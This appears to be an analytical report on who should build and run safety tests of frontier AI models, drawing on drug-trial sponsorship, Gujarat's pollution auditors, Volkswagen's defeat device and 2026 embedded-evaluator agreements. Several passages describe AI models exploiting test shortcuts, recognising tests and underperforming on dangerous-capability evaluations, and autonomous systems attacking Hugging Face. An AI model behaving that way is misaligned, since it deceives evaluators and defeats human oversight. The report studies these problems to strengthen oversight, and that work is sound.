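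For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests. METR measured how long a task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. Some testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked subject experts to try biological scenarios of their own choosing and judge how much the model would help a novice, then used their answers in its own assessment.

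An outsider's review can also be quite limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the company's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence in the report, but couldn't establish whether that evidence was right. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

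Outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using methods they chose themselves. They had up to five weeks of access, with the safety filters switched off. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's own experts then interpreted the results, rating how severe the findings were and writing the reports.

Outside tests can also suffer from weak elicitation. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest any outside tester had with GPT-5 was two to three weeks. A company may have spent months learning how to get the best out of its model, so an outsider who finds nothing in five days only weakly confirms the company's rule-out claim, though finding a dangerous ability in that time would be strong evidence. Charnock and colleagues want testers to have more time, more information about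 the model and, for the most consequential decisions, access to its internal workings. The main drawbacks are delayed releases and a greater risk of leaks.

Outside evaluators' results also depend on their choices. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successful attempts and excluded those in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites this as a reason to report such adjustments openly. In a dangerous-capability test, it is hard to decide which shortcuts to exclude, because some only exploit flaws in a badly built exercise and prove little, while others would be successful attacks on a real network, such as a hospital's.

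### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models so that the other could test them more fully.

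In the best-known result, from OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. Which company did better depends on whether the scoring penalises only wrong answers, which favours declining to answer when unsure, or counts correct answers, which favours guessing. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but judged o3 to be about as well aligned as Claude or better.

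A rival company has the skill to run a demanding test and little reason to be lenient. But it also has a reason to choose tests on which its own models do well, and it may soften its criticism if it expects to be tested in return. The exercise mainly tested behaviour, so it didn't check either company's claims to have ruled out dangerous capabilities related to weapons or cyberattacks. The same arrangement could check those claims if each company let the other design the tasks and the elicitation for a dangerous-capability test.

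### What companies' safety frameworks promise

Companies set out their thresholds, tests and responses in published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

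Several of the criteria match the premises of a rule-out claim or the ways outsiders could check them.

| What the framework should promise | Best scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches real attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Testing at regular intervals | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Allowance for improvements made after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
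| Outsiders vet or contribute to the test protocols | None above 25% | – |
| Outsiders replicate the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | All lower |
| No interference with outsiders' findings | None above 0% | All twelve at 0% |

The leading companies therefore promise fairly demanding elicitation but give outsiders little say in how they test. Most companies also leave their thresholds vague. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or below for setting numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". A company can then decide what such a phrase covers after seeing the test score.

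The ratings cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI scored only 25% for replication by outsiders because its framework leaves such work to the company's discretion, even though several outside groups had tested GPT-5 a few months earlier. A company could also score well for a detailed promise that it later breaks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since. Written commitments still matter, because outsiders can't hold a company to an outside test it never promised.

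All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outsiders report their findings without interference. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester needs OpenAI's written approval before using its work for research and publication. The terms also treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have published reports after such a review. According to the Future of Life Institute, a tester that works independently on the released version of an OpenAI model needs no approval, but by then the company has already decided that the model is safe enough to sell.

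## The argument for separating test construction from model development

If a company's own tests are weak evidence, one remedy is for somebody else to design them. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Developers gain from favourable test results.
2. Designing a test leaves room for that interest to affect the result, even if nobody intends it.
3. Readers can't see the effect or correct for it.
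4. Outside builders have less of an interest in the result.
5. A safety claim gains more in credibility from an outside builder than it loses because that builder knows the model less well.

If all five are true, someone other than the developer should build the tests on which important safety claims rest.

The first premise is true of most rule-out claims, but less clearly true of claims about hacking, where an alarming score can also attract customers. Developers also have some reason to want accurate tests, since a disaster would hurt them. The other premises need evidence, and most of it comes from older industries, where people have long argued over who should test a product.

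### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has the most evidence on the second premise. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Yet they looked no worse on most standard checks of method, and did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The review had only four papers on harms, the subject closest to AI safety, and could establish very little about them.

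Manufacturers might simply pay for trials of better drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol. Results tended to favour the drug made by the company that paid for the trial, even when every trial had industry funding.

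Oostrom found that most of the effect arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to list trials on a public register before starting them (pre-registration).

If the bias comes from choosing among results, a company could register its tests in advance and publish every run, which would be cheaper than using an outside builder. But registration wouldn't stop a company from choosing a weak test, and drug companies also do this. Oostrom found that they pick less effective drugs for comparison. The 49% figure doesn't include the effect of this choice because it covers only trials of the same drugs. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*,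 which reviewed 157 trials, found that industry-funded trials more often compared the treatment with a placebo or with nothing.

AI developers have much more freedom in designing tests than drug companies, which have few choices to make when they run blinded trials of the same antidepressants and score them on a standard scale. Changing only the harness, for example, changed GPT-5.4-mini's coding score by sixteen points. The second premise is therefore probably truer of AI than of medicine, although nobody has measured how sponsorship affects AI tests the way Oostrom did for drug trials.

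### Why readers can't just subtract the bias

Readers who know the average bias can correct for it on average, but not for any particular company. Suppose half of all companies inflate their scores by 10 points and the other half don't inflate theirs. A reader who subtracts 5 points from every score will rate the honest companies 5 points too low and the rest 5 points too high. An honest company would therefore gain from letting someone else build its tests.

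In AI, readers don't even know the average. Estimating it would require many pairs of results from developers and outsiders on the same model and measure, and Reuel and colleagues found that such pairs are rare. Customers who want to check a product themselves may find that their contract forbids it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company that offered its product to a prominent law school under terms that prohibited any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed at the last minute.

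### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the fourth premise is false as stated. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Until the trial, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors were formally independent, since they needed technical qualifications and could lose their licences for false reports.

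*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely invented results. They reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for particles in smoke, but when other engineers took the same measurements, 59% were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably measured nothing.

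The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

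False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, the figures for all pollutants give the likelihood ratio of a reported pass.

| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reported pass is true | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | 1.5 | 7.1 |

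Under the old system, an auditor's pass provided about as much evidence as the pass in the earlier example, which an AI company announced after five tries.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better firms replacing worse ones. The factories also polluted less, particularly the dirtiest. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state.

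An outside builder therefore has less of a stake in the result only if the developer neither chooses nor pays it, and perhaps only if someone also checks its work. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. Without the repeat measurements, for instance, a factory could still have bribed an auditor it had not chosen.

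The auditors who invented readings in the trial were third parties hired by the factories, which people who cite the trial sometimes miss. Ho and colleagues, for example, use it as evidence that independent audits are more truthful, and suggest that government agencies consider requiring AI vendors to hire third-party evaluators.

The comparison between the Gujarat trial and AI testing is weakest on test construction. Gujarat's auditors measured a defined quantity by a standard method, so the trial is evidence about who should run a test and report the result, but not about who should design it. The trial also relied on a second measurement, typically taken about ten days later, to establish the true value, whereas no instrument can establish whether a model would have helped an attacker. Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms, while only a handful of groups can test a leading AI model well.

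### Tests that the manufacturer knows in advance

Even a test that the manufacturer neither designed nor controls can give misleading results if the manufacturer knows it in advance. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

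Regulators had written the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on, so test construction was already separate from product development. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* records that the deception came to light because West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured emissions from cars in use. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for software that cheats the test.

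Volkswagen's software resembles an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to. The cars were also easier to check, because investigators could put an instrument on an ordinary car and measure its pollution directly. The nearest equivalent for AI is OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations, which misses rare disasters.

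Carmakers also know crash tests in advance, but those tests work much better. Euro NCAP, an independent programme, has published crash ratings of new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first criticised its tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The programme has since made its tests harder, and it warns that ratings from different periods cannot be compared.

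A crash test still works when carmakers know its details, because the simplest way to pass is to build a car that protects people. With an emissions test, the simplest way may be to build a car that detects the test and lowers its emissions only while being tested. Dangerous-capability tests are more like emissions tests in this respect, because a model can pass them by performing below its ability. An outside builder of these tests therefore has to keep the tasks secret, vary them, and check that the model did not underperform.

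Euro NCAP also had an easier start than an AI tester would have. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help sell cars to buyers who want to protect themselves. Most people harmed by an AI-assisted attack would not be the developer's customers. Dangerous-capability tests are also most useful before a model's release, when an outsider can't buy a copy.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

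Fortune (2026) published an argument for licensed AI testers that uses Boeing as a model, since the company wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward choice because two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a US House committee blamed the regulator as well as the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's employees check the company's designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but AirInsight quotes a House committee's finding that in several instances they failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. Public employees can also end up serving the company they oversee, as the FAA's managers did when they overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says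 errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

One detail of the 737 Max crashes favours tests built by developers. The crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a pilot in Boeing's own simulator test took more than ten, with a result the pilot called "catastrophic". The outside regulators' assumption was wrong and the company's test exposed the danger, but Boeing withheld the result.

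The committee investigated this aircraft because it had crashed, so its report can't show how often such delegation works. Also, the FAA could refuse to certify a plane, while most AI companies can release a model without certification.

### When an outside test is better evidence

The fifth premise depends on how much an outsider's ignorance of the model weakens a test's evidence, compared with readers' suspicion of the developer. In an invented example, 20% of models are dangerous and any single test passes 90% of safe ones. The developer knows its model well, so a test it fixes in advance misses only 10% of dangerous models. But readers suspect that the developer tried five versions and would announce any pass. The outside team runs one fixed test, but it knows the model less well, so its test misses more dangerous models.

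| Dangerous models the outside test misses | Chance of danger after a pass on it | How strong the suspicion must be for the outside test to be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3% | Above 35% |
| 25% | 6.5% | Above 53% |
| 40% | 10% | The developer's test is always better |

If readers think there is a 30% chance that the developer tried five versions, a pass on its test leaves a 4.9% chance of danger, slightly less than after a pass on the best outside test in the table. So the fifth premise is false in this example unless readers distrust the developer quite strongly or the outsiders are nearly as skilled as the developer.

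Using both tests is much better than using either alone. If the tests err independently, a model that passes both the developer's test and an outside test that misses 25% of dangerous models has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. The argument for separation is therefore a better reason to add outside tests than to abolish developers' own.

### Objections about knowledge, access, secrecy and money

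Developers know their models best, and a clumsy outside test may miss what a model can do. One solution is for outsiders to write the tasks, the scoring rules and the pass mark, while the developer's engineers help with elicitation. The outsiders then need a way to detect half-hearted help, such as comparing the engineers' effort with what the company puts into the coding benchmarks it advertises.

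A Redwood Research researcher who posts on LessWrong as Buck distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing them. Buck suspects that, when AI risks are most serious, third parties should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. This is plausible because a company has far more records of its own training and security than any outsider could create. But a rule-out claim depends mostly on a few facts, including the score on the main dangerous-capability test.

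A company can also refuse outsiders access to its model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special interfaces for researchers, or having outsiders work on the company's machines, and governments could make either compulsory. Shaming companies into cooperating is difficult. If assessors give a secretive company a bad score, its staff may dismiss them as ignorant, and if they base the score on their best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from its silence. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little. Some staff at Google DeepMind then found the project less credible.

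Some tests need secret material, such as classified research on pathogens. This counts against AI companies as much as private outsiders, and favours having government build the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the problem, since much of the work on biology tests needs no security clearance. For instance, testing a model's ability to help with laboratory methods and troubleshooting does not require secret material.

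Outside tests can also be poor, as the faults in both SWE-bench sets showed. Developers should be able to challenge individual tasks, but someone without a stake should review a random sample of the tasks too.

The objection about money is the most serious, because the case of Gujarat's auditors confirmed it. Adding other funders helps only partly, if medicine is a guide. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Influential trials may favour new drugs for reasons other than funding, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

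Governments have been reluctant to change who chooses the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that when the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body in 2002, it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the stock-market regulator had recommended it.

### Who should build which test

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to assign the development of a test.

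| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent and secure, with access to classified information | Expensive, and doesn't help other test builders to grow |
| An institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist skills and keeps oversight easy | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Freedom to experiment, and more groups able to repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
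| The AI company | Highly skilled and cheap | Conflict of interest and less quality control |

The grants could come from governments or from AI companies, and company grants would bring back the dependence that the Gujarat trial removed.

Officials choose among the four by asking first who can build a given test and then who should. Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for this but number only eight. The table applies these criteria to two tests. One is a human uplift study in biology, which tests whether a model helps people misuse published information. Its column largely follows an example in the memo. The other is a coding test like SWE-bench Verified.

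| Criterion | Biology test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Scarce | Common |
| Sensitive information | Little | None |
| Urgency | High if the harm could come soon and no good test exists | Lower, because many tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Very important, since the public would suffer it | Less important, though developers want high scores |
| Access to the model | Ordinary access, unless the developer will release the model for anyone to alter | Ordinary access |
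| Cost | Fairly low, according to the memo | Moderate, because engineers must write and check new tasks |
| Technical skill | Modest | Common among programmers |
| Ease of checking the test | Medium | High, because anyone can run it on a correct repair |
| Suggested builder | Several third parties with public grants, and perhaps companies as well | Third parties that keep the tasks private |

The biology test may cost more than the memo suggests. Uplift studies like those that Paskov and colleagues examined need many participants, and somebody has to recruit and supervise them. Who should build the test also depends on exactly what it measures. If it measured whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, its builders might need classified information and deep access to the model, and Thurnherr and colleagues would give the work to government.

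The criteria are not weighted, so two officials could use the same list and disagree. Urgency is a reason to choose the fastest builder, which will often be the company, while the incentive to prevent harm is a reason to choose a public body. Thurnherr and colleagues also ask whether a public body would notice if a test didn't work, and how long that would take. The answers can help to settle such disagreements. A developer can reasonably build a coding test, because an outsider can find a broken task in an afternoon. Checking an uplift study may require another study, so a company's conflict of interest matters more there.

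### Verifiers, insurers and public bodies

Somebody also has to judge whether the results are good enough. One proposal would have the state set safety goals and license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea, and a non-profit called Fathom has turned a version into model legislation. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, certification under Fathom's plan would give a developer a "rebuttable presumption" of having taken heightened care, which means a court would accept that it had done so unless someone proved otherwise.

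AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that in the leading proposals for private verifiers, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as Gujarat's factories did. Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than an agency and that competition will improve their standards, but under this arrangement competition could reward leniency. A developer that can keep asking verifiers until one approves has the same advantage as one that tries several versions of its own test and reports any that it passes.

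Licensing verifiers helps if the state uses the licence to control more than their qualifications. The state could also assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill under which CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with other government bodies and outside experts. This would stop a verifier from lowering the pass mark to please a client, but the verifier could still build an easy test.

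AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepts a bad test may have to pay for a disaster the test failed to predict, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately. This works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The insurer would therefore spend far less on a better test than the public would want.

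Trout (2024) proposes a scheme with more government involvement. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and independent experts would help model the risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power. A fee based only on computing power gives developers no reason to slant their tests, but it also doesn't reward them for making safer models.

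Insurers also need somebody to test the models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, suggests that third-party verification could become a box-ticking exercise. Insurance may therefore create demand for accurate tests without providing them.

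Public bodies have no product to sell and can handle secrets, but they depend on politicians for money. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury has over 100,000 staff, of whom fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. A small federal office that had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists. Ho and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies helped to set up in the 1970s to test social programmes with randomised trials. A body with several funders would depend less on any one government's budget or company's goodwill.

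| | As builder of tests | As judge of results |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | Good if it has the skills and the developer doesn't choose it | Weak if the developer pays |
| Insurer | Weak, because it has little technical knowledge or data | Useful for common losses, weak for catastrophes |
| Public body | Best for secret material, otherwise slow and expensive | Best placed to set limits for catastrophic risk, if it can resist the industry |

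The most promising combination gives each body the work it does best. A public body would set the limits, choose the testers and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Private groups would build most of the tests, developers would help with elicitation, and a second group would repeat a random share of the work. But random assignment does little good while only a few groups can do the work and most of them want to stay on good terms with the same few companies. The public body would first have to help create more testers through the measures Thurnherr and colleagues recommend, such as grants, accreditation and negotiating access to models for them.

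## How much independence the arrangements of 2026 provide

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but each company chose its own evaluators. Both companies' chief executives promised this access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who can use a developer's internal systems much as its employees do. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, under which the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access.

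Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving such access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside AI models).

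### Who builds, runs and pays for the tests

| Agreement | Who builds the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR plans its own assessments | METR | METR took no pay for its November assessment, but Anthropic's models were free to use | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in preset categories |
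| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, drawing partly on OpenAI's test results and training records | Apollo | OpenAI supplies computing power | Selected models, checkpoints and records, and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions and refuse to confirm what staff said |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire, with its own analysis tools | Goodfire | OpenAI's policy is to offer assessors pay | The model's internal activity | OpenAI's principles let it request redactions |
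| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | METR | OpenAI's policy is to offer assessors pay | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's principles let it request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI, with some of Transluce's own tests | OpenAI ran the tests under review, and Transluce can run its own | Transluce takes no pay, and OpenAI covers computing power | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

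OpenAI's four agreements do little to make the evidence for the rule-out claims in its system cards more independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Evidence on a separate question, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, will still come from the sort of tests OpenAI already had.

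METR has the most freedom to design its own work at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and designs its own searches and elicitation experiments. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

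Transluce, by contrast, will mainly examine tests that OpenAI built, though it can also use some of its own. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose). The six-week review could show that these tests are too narrow, but it leaves little time to build better ones.

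Goodfire's work is further from an independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence of their safety.

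### What employee-like access means

Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

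OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

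Conversations with employees matter because records contain only what somebody chose to write down. An engineer might mention over lunch that the team abandoned a monitoring test after it gave awkward results, and an evaluator who had never heard of the test wouldn't know to ask for it. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, which will discourage anyone who wants to raise a concern quietly.

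OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says the programme fulfils the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but says the programme falls short of Altman's own promise. Both judgments seem right, since Anthropic's summary of the Accord's pledge does not mention employee-like access.

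### What OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out of a report

OpenAI can limit what its evaluators publish, according to the terms from Transluce and Apollo. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it isn't an outside arbitrator.

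The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will study at least one such model, and outsiders can't look for faults in these models themselves. Transluce must stay silent whether or not it finds sabotage, so the public can't infer anything from its silence. The board's committee will receive the full findings, so a bad result could still change what OpenAI does.

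Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement can matter a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the statements Apollo wants to publish would damage OpenAI, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 70% of the damaging statements and 10% of the harmless ones. Once readers know that OpenAI refused, the chance that the statement was damaging rises from 20% to 64%. If Apollo had to hide the refusal, the chance would stay at 20%. Refusing therefore makes readers more suspicious of OpenAI, which gives it a reason to confirm harmless statements promptly.

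These terms are still a clear improvement for OpenAI's testers. A year earlier, OpenAI required written approval before publication, and its contract excerpts treated even the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester could not have explained what had limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Apollo also reports that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

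Anthropic's terms also quickly changed to give reviewers more independence. The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October was written under an older agreement that let the company veto publication or redact anything. For METR's review of automated AI research, published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to the findings. Under the agreement announced in October, Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

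Limiting what the company can withhold to a narrow list of categories keeps it from hiding results merely because they are embarrassing, but some of the most informative evidence about a model may concern its architecture, which the list may cover.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give companies time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. For other findings, it lets a company announce the problem and the repair together. Unless the evaluator tested the repaired system, the evidence that the repair works comes from the company alone.

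### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Evaluators had set out their own demands before either company announced an agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity. The letter asks companies to admit and protect evaluators, which benefits the evaluators themselves, but most of its conditions would also make their findings more credible.

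Under the first condition, independence, evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI's 2025 policy met the payment requirement, since it offered every assessor payment but never tied it to the result. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large business partnership in December 2025, and if that counts as significant business, Accenture doesn't qualify as independent of Anthropic.

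The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Both companies have brought in more than one group. But at OpenAI each group assesses a different subject, so if Apollo finds no sign of subversion in training, none of the other three groups repeats its assessment.

The letter allows redactions to published results if they have a time limit and protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to request the removal of any non-public information from Transluce's report is broader than this, and the ban on results about internal-only models clearly does not meet these conditions. Anthropic's terms come much closer to meeting them, although the letter does not list legally privileged material as a reason for redaction. The letter also calls for evaluators to be able to speak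 to the board without a filter, which Transluce can do through the committee.

Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after they criticise a company. Transluce intends to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it hasn't settled the details with OpenAI. OpenAI will therefore be deciding how much access to give Transluce at about the time it reads Transluce's first report. This gives Transluce a reason to avoid unnecessary offence, even if nobody threatens it.

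The final condition is the same access as the company's highly privileged employees have, including private conversations with relevant staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets this condition, but OpenAI's agreements fall far short.

### Dangers that appear before the final checkpoint

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before a model went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

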